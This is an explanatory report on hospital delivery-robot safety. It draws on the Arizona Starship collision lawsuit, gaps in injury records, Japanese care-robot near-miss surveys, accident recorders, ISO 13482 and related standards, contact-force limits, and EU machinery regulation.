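The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, whose six-wheeled machines deliver takeaway food. King (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that by June 2026 the company had 1,200 robots and was moving them from more than 60 campuses to cities.

On 22 September 2023, a 73-year-old attendant was working near the entrance to a parking garage on the Tempe campus, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). According to the police report, as summarised in Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026), she was trying to speak to someone about a parked vehicle when a delivery robot crossed the pavement in front of her. She waited for it to pass and then walked behind it. The robot reversed into her, and she fell on her back.

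The robot began to leave, then reversed again. Carey writes that it ran into her again as she lay on the ground, but the police report, quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, says only that it "heads toward" her.

She received treatment at the scene for a 4-inch (10 cm) cut near her left elbow, and later had back pain and trouble walking. Her lawsuit says doctors then diagnosed a spinal fracture, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The attending officer documented the cut, so a database built from first reports could have classed this as a minor injury.

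Starship gave video from the robot to the police. One of its employees also asked for the attendant's details so he could offer her insurance information and "promo codes" for the delivery service.

### The lawsuit and Starship's defence

The attendant is suing Starship and an unnamed remote operator for negligence. She is also suing under strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. FOX 10 Phoenix reports that she claims the robot's software and sensors were defective and that Starship was using the campus as a testing ground. She alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards into her. Her lawyers presumably allege both possibilities because they do not know which one happened.

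Arizona requires companies to have someone who monitors such robots and can take control of them. The companies must also carry insurance. A lawyer told KYMA that the minimum is $100,000 for each robot, but Carey gives a figure of $10,000.

Starship blames the attendant's negligence, injuries she already had, and a third party, and argues that she has to prove any breach of duty. Medical records could show whether she had earlier injuries. The negligence claim is harder to reconcile with the police account, in which she waited for the robot to pass. But that account does not establish why the robot reversed, and none of the press coverage gives Starship's explanation.

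*Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reported the suit on 17 July 2026. It also described a New Jersey cyclist who planned to sue over a different delivery robot. Coverage of the Arizona case up to the end of July mentions no trial, settlement or ruling, so no court had tested either side's claims by then.

### What could happen in a hospital corridor

Hospital staff and patients also wait for robots to pass and then walk behind them. This is usually sensible, but it is dangerous if the robot reverses without checking behind it.

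Suppose a stationary robot 0.6 m wide starts to reverse, accelerating at 0.5 m/s², just as someone steps behind it, 0.5 m away. The robot covers the gap in 1.4 s and reaches 0.7 m/s. To get clear, the person has to walk about 0.9 m, which is the robot's width plus the depth of their body. An adult walking at 1.1 m/s does this in 0.8 s. A patient with a walking frame who moves at 0.4 m/s needs 2.3 s, so the robot hits them. If the robot beeped for two seconds before moving, the patient would have 3.4 s and could get clear, unless the beep made them stop to look.

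A protective field behind the robot would be better than a beep. A hospital should check that the field covers the robot's full width and still works with a cart attached, since a towed cart can block a rear-facing scanner.

The second reversal raises a separate problem because a scanner can miss a person the robot has just knocked down, who may be lying under its beam. This makes MiR's automatic restart dangerous when somebody has fallen, although it is convenient when somebody has only walked past.

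Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, describe how a driverless forklift restarted automatically and killed a warehouse worker at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015. The forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors detected an obstruction, probably a piece of plastic caught on its forks. Investigators believe the worker bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' view, and pulled the plastic away. The forklift then resumed its work and lowered the forks onto him. The manufacturer's instructions were to press the emergency stop first. A nurse with no more training could make the same mistake when kneeling to free a blanket from a robot's wheels, although there would be less weight overhead.

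A safer rule would keep the robot stopped after any contact until a person releases it, provided staff can still push it aside.

People can control both Starship's robots and TUGs remotely. Someone investigating a hospital collision might therefore have to find out whether the order to move came from software, the manufacturer's staff or, given TUG's past security flaws, an intruder.

The consequences could be worse in a hospital, although medical help would be much closer. The Starship robot hit the attendant's lower leg and she fell, and many patients fall more easily than a working parking attendant.

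### What injury records count

Researchers have counted robot injuries at work, but mostly in factories. The table lists figures from *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) and *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). Apart from the Ohio count, both papers took these figures from other sources.

| Injuries | Years | Number | Paper |
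|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-related incidents causing severe injury, US | 2015–2022 | 77 | Suresh and colleagues |
| Robot-related compensation claims, Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | Suresh and colleagues |
| Robot-related deaths at work, US | 1992–2017 | 41 | Suresh and colleagues |
| Robot-related deaths at work, US | 1992–2015 | 61 | Winfield and colleagues |
| Severe accidents with industrial robots or similar machines, Finland | 1989–2006 | 25 | Winfield and colleagues |

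The two counts of US deaths show how uncertain such figures are. The count for the longer period is lower by 20, which is possible only if the researchers searched differently or disagreed about what counts as a robot. Officials investigate deaths more thoroughly than other injuries, so counts of minor injuries such as bruises are likely to be much less reliable.

The 77 severe incidents come from reports that employers send to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration when a worker has an injury such as an amputation or one that leads to a hospital admission. These reports don't cover patients whom a robot knocks down, and they usually leave out injuries such as a nurse's sprained wrist, which rarely requires admission. Suresh and colleagues do not say whether any of the 77 incidents involved a hospital robot, but even if none did, the figure could not show that hospital robots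 are safe.

The Ohio claims contain more detail. Twelve came from healthcare and social assistance, and 64 across all industries involved mobile robots. Suresh and colleagues do not report how many claims belong to both groups, so anywhere from 0 to 12 of the healthcare claims could have involved a mobile robot. The median healthcare claim cost $4,419, compared with $532 for all claims, though a median of 12 claims is not very reliable. Across all industries, falls, slips and trips made up 10.6% of claims but 29.5% of costs. In hospitals, the greatest danger from a robot may be that it makes someone fall.

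None of these counts separates out hospital delivery robots or includes the hours that robots worked, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Records of surgical robots are much better in this respect. Winfield and colleagues cite a study of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration that found 1,391 patient injuries in more than 1.75 million procedures, or about one reported injury per 1,260 procedures. That rate probably leaves out some injuries, but no comparable figure exists for delivery robots.

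### Near-misses in Japanese care facilities

Mitsubishi Research Institute's *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業 報告書* (2021), a study of care-robot safety funded by the Japanese government, covers robots used around frail people more directly. Its survey went to 1,517 facilities that had introduced such robots, and 639 replied. In the previous year, 29 of these had recorded an accident that needed medical care, and 89 had recorded a near-miss.

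Most of these events involved sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, which Japan counts as care robots. In one case, a staff member who had not yet learned the buttons on a new device was slow to notice a problem, and a resident fell and broke a bone. The study also covered walking aids, toilets and machines that help lift people, among other devices. A companion guide, Mitsubishi Research Institute's *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021), gives 27 examples of accidents and near-misses, none of which involves a delivery robot. The survey therefore provides no injury rate for robots in corridors, but it shows how care facilities record trouble with robots.

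Facilities with a committee on the safe use of robots and similar technology were much more likely to report near-misses. Of the 195 with a committee, 47 (24%) reported near-misses. The survey's totals imply that only 42 of the other 444 (9%) did. Much of this difference probably arises because facilities with committees look for near-misses and record them. They may also use more robots, and some may have set up a committee because of earlier incidents, though only 13 of the 195 gave frequent accidents or near-misses as a reason.

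The number of near-misses also seems low. The facilities that gave figures reported about 72 accidents and 369 near-misses, or roughly five near-misses per accident. The study cites Heinrich's law, an industrial safety rule of thumb of 300 near-misses for every 30 accidents, or ten per accident. The survey also defined near-misses broadly, including falls that needed no medical care, which should have raised the ratio. Heinrich's law is too rough to give the true number, but Mitsubishi Research Institute itself warns that facilities may overlook minor events.

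In one example from its interviews, staff at a facility sometimes bumped a lifting device into a toilet door or a wheelchair, but did not consider this a near-miss because the bumps were slight. If nurses felt the same about a delivery robot that brushed against a bed, the robot's record would show no incidents until it brushed against a patient's leg.

Little of this information reaches the robots' makers. Only 49 of the 639 facilities (7.7%) told makers about near-misses, and 13 of the 23 makers that replied had received no reports of accidents or near-misses from facilities. A maker may therefore sincerely believe its robot has a clean record when facilities have had incidents they didn't report.

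### Why few reports do not prove few injuries

An injury caused by a delivery robot can be missing from a national database for several reasons. A robot that only carries goods may not count as a medical device, so the hospital may have no duty to report the injury to a device regulator. If the contact was minor, the record may stay in the hospital's own files. Hospitals in England report more than two million safety incidents a year, according to Winfield and colleagues. A few robot collisions would be hard to find among them unless the reporting form had a field for robots.

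The description of the event may also fail to mention the robot. Schoonover and colleagues note that injury records have no standard codes for robots. The Ohio researchers had to search claims for words such as "robot" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle), then read 2,399 of them to find the 1,076 that qualified. Each claim had only one to three sentences about what happened. If a nurse fell over a TUG and wrote "tripped over cart in hallway", this kind of search would probably miss the claim, and its official category would be a trip.

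A robot can also cause injuries without touching anyone. On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot crossed a street in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. Up to nine people were hurt when standing passengers fell, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. In a hospital, a porter might swerve to avoid a robot and tip a patient out of a wheelchair. Staff would probably record this as a fall from a wheelchair, especially if the robot had left before they filled in the form.

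For example, if staff reported one contact in five, and one in four of those reports mentioned the robot, a researcher could find records of only five contacts in a hundred.

Even injuries that become public may do so by luck. 404 Media obtained the Arizona police report through a public records request a year after the collision. An internal incident form from a private hospital would be much harder to get. Public databases can also introduce new errors. AI Incident Database's *Incident 813* describes the Arizona collision as happening in September 2023 but lists the incident date as 19 September 2024, the day the press published the police report. The database's automatic classifier also gave the collision a secondary category of "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", and nobody had corrected this.

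This evidence does not show that hospital robots injure many people. The true number may be small, because the robots are slow and stop often. But collisions do happen, and some came to light only because researchers visited the wards for Mutlu and Forlizzi's study of TUG.

A hospital could improve its records cheaply by adding a box to its incident form for staff to tick if a robot was nearby, even if it touched nobody. The hospital would also need to log how many hours its robots run on each ward. Anyone searching national records should try product names such as TUG and Moxi as well as the word "robot", because a nurse may write only the product name.

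### How to investigate a robot accident

Winfield and colleagues argue that robots working among the public need accident investigations as rigorous as those in aviation. They propose that every robot carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store timestamped sensor data, motor commands and relevant information about the robot's internal state. For Pepper, a humanoid robot, the data would include camera images, sound, movements, battery level, network connection, position and the software's high-level decisions.

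Investigators would combine these data with witness statements and physical evidence, then use why-because analysis. They work backwards from the accident and draw a graph of its causes. For each proposed cause, they ask whether the next event would still have happened without it. If so, the cause was not necessary, and they remove the link.

The paper works through an invented case in which an older woman falls at home and her robot fails to call for help. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall. They attribute its failure to call for help partly to a lost network connection and partly to sensors that a cleaner had probably damaged with disinfectant. The same damage could happen in a hospital, where staff disinfect equipment all day.

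Winfield and colleagues would assign the investigation to an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the site, and an engineer from the manufacturer. They found no existing body that runs such investigations for robots in public places, and doubted that England's care and workplace regulators had the expertise. They also want organisations to record near-misses, so that investigators can learn from events that hurt nobody.

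The Tallinn crash shows why independent incident records matter. The city's transport company alleged that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship replied that its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. Starship may well be right, but outsiders have to rely on data held by one side of the dispute.

### What a recorder would have settled in Arizona

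Starship's robot recorded video, which may show the attendant and the fall. But video alone cannot show whether the software recognised her as a person, or who ordered the robot to reverse. The table lists what a full recorder could have added.

| Question | Useful data | Would it give an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot detect her before reversing? | Sensor readings and the software's list of obstacles | Probably |
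| Did software or the operator order the reversal? | Motor commands, with the source of each | Yes, if the recorder stores the operator's commands |
| Did the robot hit her again on the ground? | Video, position and motion sensors | Probably |
| Did the fall fracture her spine? | Medical records | No |
| Was Starship negligent? | All of the above, and Starship's testing records | No, but it would give a court better evidence |

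The repair depends on the first two answers. If the sensors missed her, Starship would need to improve what the robot can detect behind it. If they detected her and the software reversed the robot anyway, the fault would be in the software's decision logic. If the operator ordered the reversal, the remedy might be a rear stop that the operator cannot override. Without the data, Starship could make all three changes and still not know which one had fixed the problem.

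Laser scans are easy to store. A scanner that takes 1,000 two-byte readings 20 times a second produces about 3.5 GB a day, which fits on a cheap memory card. Camera images and sound are harder to justify on a ward because they record patients when they are vulnerable. A hospital could keep the scans continuously and save images only around a sudden stop or a contact, but it would then have no images of events the robot failed to detect.

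The recorder's retention time matters more for a robot whose behaviour depends on its past. Winfield and colleagues report that aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold only 30 seconds. Thirty seconds might cover a collision, but not a near-miss ten minutes earlier that changed how the robot drove. Even 25 hours would not cover a learned update from the previous month. A hospital robot's recorder should therefore also store the robot's mode, its software version, and the past events that still affect its behaviour.

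The proposal has a serious difficulty, because encouraging staff to speak openly may conflict with giving injured people the evidence they need. In aviation, safety investigators often keep their evidence separate from legal claims so that people will speak openly. Hospital staff may need the same protection, because a nurse who left a trolley in the robot's path would otherwise have good reason to keep quiet. But if the recorder's data also couldn't be used in court, someone in the attendant's position would still have to prove her case without knowing why the robot reversed. One solution would be to protect what staff tell investigators while giving the injured person the robot's data.

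## ISO 13482 and the standards that stop at the hospital door

Injury records are too sparse to show how dangerous a delivery robot is in a hospital, so makers and buyers rely on technical standards, which set out what a designer has to check before the robot operates near people. The closest match is ISO 13482, an international standard for robots that serve people outside industry. Its procedure is sound, but its scope fits hospitals less well, and related standards also leave gaps.

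### What the 2014 edition requires

The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types of robot. Mobile servant robots move around and do tasks such as fetching and carrying. Physical assistant robots, such as exoskeletons, support a person's body, and person carrier robots transport people. A delivery robot most closely resembles a mobile servant robot, although taking linen to a basement is not really personal care. A later ISO guide (2019) covers how to apply the standard to all service robots, which gives makers of delivery robots some basis for using it.

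The maker begins by identifying hazards. The standard groups them under 15 headings, including batteries, the robot's shape, navigation errors and people's failure to notice the robot. The maker then estimates each risk and reduces it in a fixed order. Jacobs, in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, a set of slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, explains this order using a robot arm:

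1. **Safer design.** The designer tries to remove the hazard, for example by choosing motors too weak to crush anyone.
2. **Protective measures.** If the risk is still too high, the designer adds safeguards, such as a control system that limits the arm's force.
3. **Information for users.** Warnings and instructions deal only with the risk that remains.

This order puts the most dependable measures first. A weak motor cannot crush anyone even if everything else fails, but a force limiter protects people only while it works, and a warning sign only if someone reads it.

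The standard also sets a minimum performance level for safeguards that depend on the control system. Jacobs gives the levels proposed for person carriers while the 2014 edition was still a draft. A small, slow carrier needed level c for its protective stop, and a larger or faster one needed level e. The larger ones also needed level e for avoiding collisions, although, according to a note, sensors might not achieve it. These draft figures show that the committee linked reliability to the harm a robot could do and recognised sensing as a weak point, but they do not apply to delivery robots.

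Finally, the maker verifies that the robot meets its specification and validates that it is safe in its intended use. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a maker can ignore every "should" and still claim to comply.

### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose a robot carrying meals and a patient with a walking frame approach a blind corner from opposite sides. Neither is visible to the other until they are 1.5 m apart.

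The robot could knock the patient over, trap them against the wall, or startle them into falling without touching them. The standard lists these possibilities under several headings, including robot motion, navigation errors and lack of awareness, so the assessor has to combine them into one event.

The next step is to estimate the risk. A broken hip can cause permanent harm, and the robot may pass this corner many times a day. On the general risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a severe injury and frequent exposure lead to performance level d if the person has some chance of getting out of the way, and to e if they have almost none. The required level for a patient with a walking frame is therefore e. If ISO 13482 sets a different level for that type of robot, that level applies instead, because ISO 13482 is the more specific standard.

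Safer design comes first, and the obvious change is to slow the robot down. The right speed depends on who might come round the corner. The table uses the same reaction time and braking rate as the earlier stopping examples.

| Person coming round the corner | Their speed | Fastest the robot can go and still stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with a walking frame | 0.4 m/s | 1.10 m/s |
| Adult at ISO's assumed walking speed | 1.6 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
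| Running child | 3.0 m/s | 0.18 m/s |

A robot can stop more easily for a patient than for anyone else, but hitting a patient would probably do the most harm. According to a footnote in ISO 13482, designers should consider whether figures such as the assumed walking speed suit elderly people and children, and the table shows how much this can change the design. To stop for the running child, the robot could move at only 0.18 m/s, which few hospitals would accept. If it swung wide to double the sight distance to 3 m, it could travel at 0.59 m/s and still stop in time.

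Protective measures come next. As at the earlier blind corner, the protective field cannot slow the robot before the patient appears, and a slow zone on the map is not safety-rated. The maker could instead place beacons where the robot may drive fast and have the robot's safety system read them. The robot would drive slowly everywhere else, so a broken beacon would delay deliveries without endangering anyone.

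The maker then has to tell the hospital about the remaining risk. The manual could give the shortest sight distance at which the robot can stop, along with the load and floor conditions assumed. Patients will not read the manual, so the hospital has to act on it. According to a report from the Finnish research institute VTT, the general machinery standard, ISO 12100, separates the designer's measures from the user's, which include safe procedures, supervision, training and extra safeguards. Moving a linen trolley that blocks the view round the corner is one of the user's measures.

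To verify this, a tester could push a dummy round the corner at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches with its heaviest load on a wet floor. If the robot stopped in time in all 30 runs, the tester could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate was below about 10%. This test can reveal a wrong stopping distance or a badly placed scanner, but the evidence for level d or e has to come from calculation.

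### What the revision changes

ISO has been working on a second edition for several years. Its draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general, including those for professional use. A delivery robot therefore no longer has to be classed as a personal servant to be covered. The draft drops the requirements for robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and lifts.

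Jacobs had argued that service robots were too varied for a single detailed standard. To solve this, the committee organised the draft mainly by hazard instead of by robot type. For most hazards, the draft covers safer design, safeguards, information for users and verification in turn. This should make it harder for a maker to list a hazard, add a warning and never test whether it works.

The draft also covers physical contact more explicitly. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits, and it has separate clauses for collisions and for contact that is part of the robot's job. The distinction matters on a ward because a patient may lean on a robot to take a cup from it, and a robot designed to treat every touch as a collision could not do this task.

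The draft changes the treatment of functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control systems that protect people, mostly by adding detail. The 2014 edition covers required performance in about two pages, whereas the draft has a mandatory 17-page annex.

Several of the draft's headings cover problems hospitals have already had. One is about restarting after a stop, which matters when a fallen patient may be lying below the scanner's beam. Another is about moving the robot in an emergency, and a third is about a single device that commands several robots, as TUG's server did.

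None of this is in force yet. ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, and had not published it by June 2026. The entry for the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), gives a publication date of 22 March 2026 but lists the document as unpublished. On 3 August 2026 the Serbian standards institute listed ISO's 2014 edition as published and due for revision, so the new edition had probably not appeared by then. Before signing a contract, a hospital should check the current status and ask the maker which edition it is citing. Compliance with the 2014 edition is weak evidence of cybersecurity, because that edition has no separate clause on it.

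### Where each standard stops

According to its short description, the revision does not cover robots used in industrial or medical applications. Read literally, that could exclude a robot taking chemotherapy drugs to a ward. The full scope in the 2024 draft more precisely excludes "robots as medical devices", so a hospital robot that only carries meals or linen could still be covered.

A robot that does several jobs is harder to classify. Florence, the robot in the Singapore trial, brought refreshments and measured blood pressure. The draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope, so it could cover serving refreshments while the measurements fell under medical standards. The assessor would then have to consider what happens when Florence does both on one visit.

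The draft also excludes driverless industrial trucks that ISO 3691-4 covers. A heavy robot that pulls linen carts might count as one, while a lighter robot carrying samples past the same patients would come under ISO 13482.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the latest edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, excludes medical robots, healthcare robots, and service robots in places open to the public. It also excludes uses with hygiene requirements and the hazards of mounting an arm on a moving base. Several of these exclusions apply to Moxi, a hospital robot with an arm on a wheeled base.

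Four other standards add something useful.

| Standard | What it adds | Its limit on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Safety requirements and tests for driverless industrial trucks | Assumes a workplace, not a corridor full of patients |
| UL 3300 | Requirements covering fire, electric shock and injury for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Assesses the product, not the particular ward |
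| ISO 31101 | A safety management system for organisations that provide services using robots | Does not set design requirements for the robot |
| IEC 60601-1 | Basic safety and essential performance of medical electrical equipment | Applies only if the robot is such equipment |

ISO 3691-4 addresses a problem many robots have with detecting someone on the floor. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's two test cylinders, one for a standing person and one for a person lying down. But the paper points out that industrial standards of this kind assume healthy, working-age adults who have been introduced to the risks, which rules out most patients.

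ISO 31101 may be the most neglected of the four standards. It applies to the organisation running the robot service, which could be the hospital itself, and many of the problems in earlier sections came from how hospitals used their robots.

ISO is at an early stage of drafting a more general standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. The April 2026 working draft would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. It too excludes medical devices and the transport of people, along with hazards that involve specific hygiene requirements. The hygiene exclusion could matter even for a meal robot, because staff have to disinfect it.

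Hospitals can still use these standards for robots outside their scope, but someone has to choose which parts to apply, justify them for the ward and identify what the standards don't cover. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 notes that its principles can be useful for the robots it excludes, and an assessor can use the horizontal test cylinder from ISO 3691-4 for a robot that is not a truck.

### Where the limits on contact force come from

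The designer of a robot that may touch people needs to know how hard the contact can safely be. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 could not specify this because "no exhaustive and internationally recognized data" on impacts existed at the time. It expressed hope that later editions might include figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

In industrial robotics, ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, covers robot arms that share a workspace with people. Jacobs explains that it sets force and pressure thresholds for different parts of the body, based on published research and pain tolerance tests. It distinguishes impacts, in which the body can recoil, from clamping, in which it cannot. In the main pain study, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain.

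According to its foreword, that ISO document is relevant only together with the industrial robot standards. Those standards exclude places open to the public, so a manufacturer who applies the document's limits to a robot on a ward is using them outside their intended purpose.

Researchers cannot ethically inflict serious injuries on volunteers, so injury data must come from other sources. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) reports that most impact experiments used the bodies of older adults who had died. The resulting estimates of injury risk are less certain than those from younger bodies, although older bodies might seem ideal for studying risks in hospitals. Researchers have tried to adjust for age with scaling rules. Sex matters too, because women on average lose more bone than men as they age.

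Pain is a reasonable warning of injury in healthy adults, who feel the pressure and pull away. It is less reliable for patients who have numb feet, are sedated or have skin that tears easily. The Mainz study did not include children, and scaling down an adult's limit by weight would not account for differences in height, since a bumper at an adult's shin may be level with a small child's thigh or hip.

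Even a perfect pain limit would miss the most likely serious injury, which is a fall. Suppose a 60 kg patient stands still with their centre of mass 0.1 m in front of their heels, and a robot pushes them backwards at a height of 0.9 m. If they do not step back or hold on to something, the force needed to tip them is

F = 60 × 9.81 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 65 N

That is about the weight of a 7 kg bag. Spread over a hip, it would probably not hurt, and a healthy adult would just take a step. Hamad and colleagues describe crash-dummy tests of service robots and personal mobility devices that predicted severe head injuries when the person fell to the ground after the first impact. The researchers who ran the tests suggested softer materials or lower speeds.

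Speed matters because it directly sets the force of an impact. Imagine that the robot's padding and the person's leg together behave like a spring of stiffness k, and that the leg is against a wall. If the robot has mass m and speed v, and its motors and brakes have no effect during the impact, all its energy of motion goes into the spring:

½mv² = ½kx²

Here x is how far the spring compresses. The peak force is kx, so

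F = v√(km)

At a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a 100 kg robot moving at 0.3 m/s produces a peak force of 300 N. Doubling its speed, or adding a 300 kg load at the original speed, raises the force to 600 N. A maker who measures the contact force with an empty robot could therefore report half the force a patient would feel from one carrying that load.

### The robot that had to rely on its bumper

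Memmesheimer and colleagues tested three service robots in Germany between 2023 and 2025. One recommended books in a library, another picked up litter in a park, and the third swept a pedestrian underpass. The team included specialists from IFA and the testing company TÜV SÜD. None worked in a hospital, but all three robots were meant for places where children, older people and distracted passers-by might be around.

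The litter robot had a depth camera that helped it avoid people, but only its bumper was part of a safety function, so the robot's formal protection of people began only on contact.

The team tested the camera anyway, using objects that industrial tests leave out. Two represented a five-year-old, one standing and one squatting. The others were a hiking pole 2 cm thick and a chrome tube 1.1 cm thick, which represented the leg of a charcoal grill. The camera detected the objects in most cases but missed the chrome tube in one test. Shiny, thin tubes are hard to detect, even for safety-rated laser scanners. Hospitals have many of them, because drip stands, bed rails and walking frames are often polished metal.

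Because so much depended on the bumper, the team drove the robot into instruments that imitate the stiffness of human tissue and recorded the force. The robot's target speed in autonomous mode was 0.3 m/s. Under remote control, it went faster, and the impact force exceeded the acceptable level.

The paper does not give the remote-control speed or how far the force exceeded the limit. Under the formula, if the force at 0.3 m/s were two-thirds of the limit, a robot with the same body, bumper and brakes would exceed the limit at any speed above 0.45 m/s, which is still a slow walk.

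A certificate covers only the modes and uses it names. Hospital robots often have a second driving mode, such as TUG's remote control or an engineer's joystick. A hospital should ask for the tested speed, load and attachments in each mode. If the maker tested only autonomous driving, the simplest remedy may be a safety-rated speed limit that also applies under remote control.

The software version also belongs on that list. Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically record the exact versions on their robots, which were still under development. Their measurements are useful, but nobody can now tell which later versions they apply to.

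The underpass robot did better on detection. Its certified laser scanner detected a black test cylinder in time, and the robot stopped at the edge of a staircase. The staircase result is encouraging because MiR warns that its scanners cannot reliably detect a drop, but the paper does not report repeated runs.

The team ended its safety tests after the controlled trials, reasoning that the robots had not changed. They then observed the robots' other abilities in a working library, a public park and an open underpass. The decision was practical, because collision tests there would have put passers-by at risk. But the surroundings had changed, and a hospital that relies on a manufacturer's laboratory tests faces the same problem when its robot first enters a ward.

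### Why cutting the power suits wheels but not legs

Nearly all these standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. This is true of most wheeled robots. When someone presses the emergency stop on one of MiR's robots, the motors lose power and spring-applied brakes engage. Electricity holds such brakes open against a spring, so a cut cable or a flat battery also stops the robot, and no computer has to make a correct decision.

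The reliability of such a stop is also easy to calculate. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite an example from Siemens, their employer, in which two monitored switches cut the power. The switches fail dangerously about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or once in roughly 79,000 years of continuous operation.

Brakes that engage without power have a drawback in a hospital, because they also hold a robot in place if it loses power in a doorway. Staff need a way to release the brakes, and to do so on a ramp without letting the robot roll away.

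A robot that balances on two legs falls over if it loses power, a problem Ding and colleagues call the fail-passive gap. To stop safely, a walking humanoid has to keep its motors, sensors and balancing software working, possibly with one foot in the air. It may have to finish the step before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can cause a fall. Engineers can often reduce the risk from a wheeled base by making it brake harder, at least until it starts to tip, but how hard a humanoid can brake without falling changes from moment to moment during each step.

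They tried this with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, by cutting its communication link in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s, but 12 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, with 95% confidence. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.1 m during the slowest stop. The team could calculate the reliability of the sensors and the safety controller outside the robot, but not of the balancing software, which ran on an ordinary computer with no safety rating, so they do not claim a performance level for the whole system.

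A robot with a humanoid upper body does not necessarily have this problem. Florence and Moxi both drive on wheels, so cutting the power can still be a sensible way to stop them. But makers may soon offer hospitals robots that walk. They sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics press release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), which also lists safety standards among the obstacles to their wider use.

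Ding and colleagues' robot worked in a partly enclosed area, with a light curtain across the open side that stopped it if anyone entered. A hospital could set up something similar in a storeroom, but a corridor has to stay open to patients.

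## Who regulates a hospital delivery robot in Europe and the United States

Makers must obey the law, but following a technical standard is usually optional. A hospital courier robot might carry medicines from the pharmacy and blood samples to the laboratory, with a safety-rated scanner that stops it for people. The European Union treats such a robot as a machine, and its maker normally certifies it without an outside check. In the United States, no federal agency normally approves it before sale. Both systems are harder to apply when the robot carries a patient or changes its own behaviour.

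### The courier as a machine in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 governs new robots. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), that directive was written on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement, and it set no requirements for autonomous machines. The Commission also wanted new rules because software updates can change a machine's behaviour after sale and makers may struggle to assess machine learning fully beforehand.

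Which law applies depends on when the maker first supplies each individual robot in the EU. If a hospital received six delivery robots in December 2026 and six identical ones in February 2027, the two batches could fall under different laws.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the route for conformity assessment depends on whether Annex I lists the product. Some routes require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Others depend on harmonised standards, European standards that makers can follow to show they meet the law.

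| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A machine outside Annex I, such as an ordinary courier | The maker |
| A separately sold device that detects people, such as a safety scanner (Part B) | The maker, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the maker follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| A self-evolving system that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function (Part A) | Always a notified body |

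A maker that assesses its own delivery robot must still do a risk assessment, meet the safety requirements in Annex III and sign a declaration before adding the CE mark. It must also keep the technical file for ten years.

A hospital can take on the manufacturer's duties if it completes a bare robot base or alters a finished robot. For example, its engineers might add a tall shelf that the manufacturer had not planned for and that makes the robot likely to tip. If the robot then needs new measures to keep it stable, the shelf could be a "substantial modification", which would require the hospital to carry out a new conformity assessment.

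### What the machine has to do

Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery either to work in an enclosed zone or to carry devices that detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" nearby that could create a risk. A hospital cannot enclose a working corridor, so a delivery robot needs the detectors. Read literally, "any human" includes a patient lying below the scanner's beam. Where current technology cannot meet the objective, the law requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible.

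The robot must also be able to brake safely with every load and on every slope its maker allows. It may restart automatically after a stop only if doing so creates no hazard. The two-second automatic restart described earlier is therefore hard to justify if the sensors cannot detect someone who has fallen.

Where a supervisory function is relevant, a remote supervisor may only start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see the area and the protective devices are working. Remotely driving the robot down a ward to finish a delivery would appear to break this rule. The robot's control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when someone is controlling the robot remotely.

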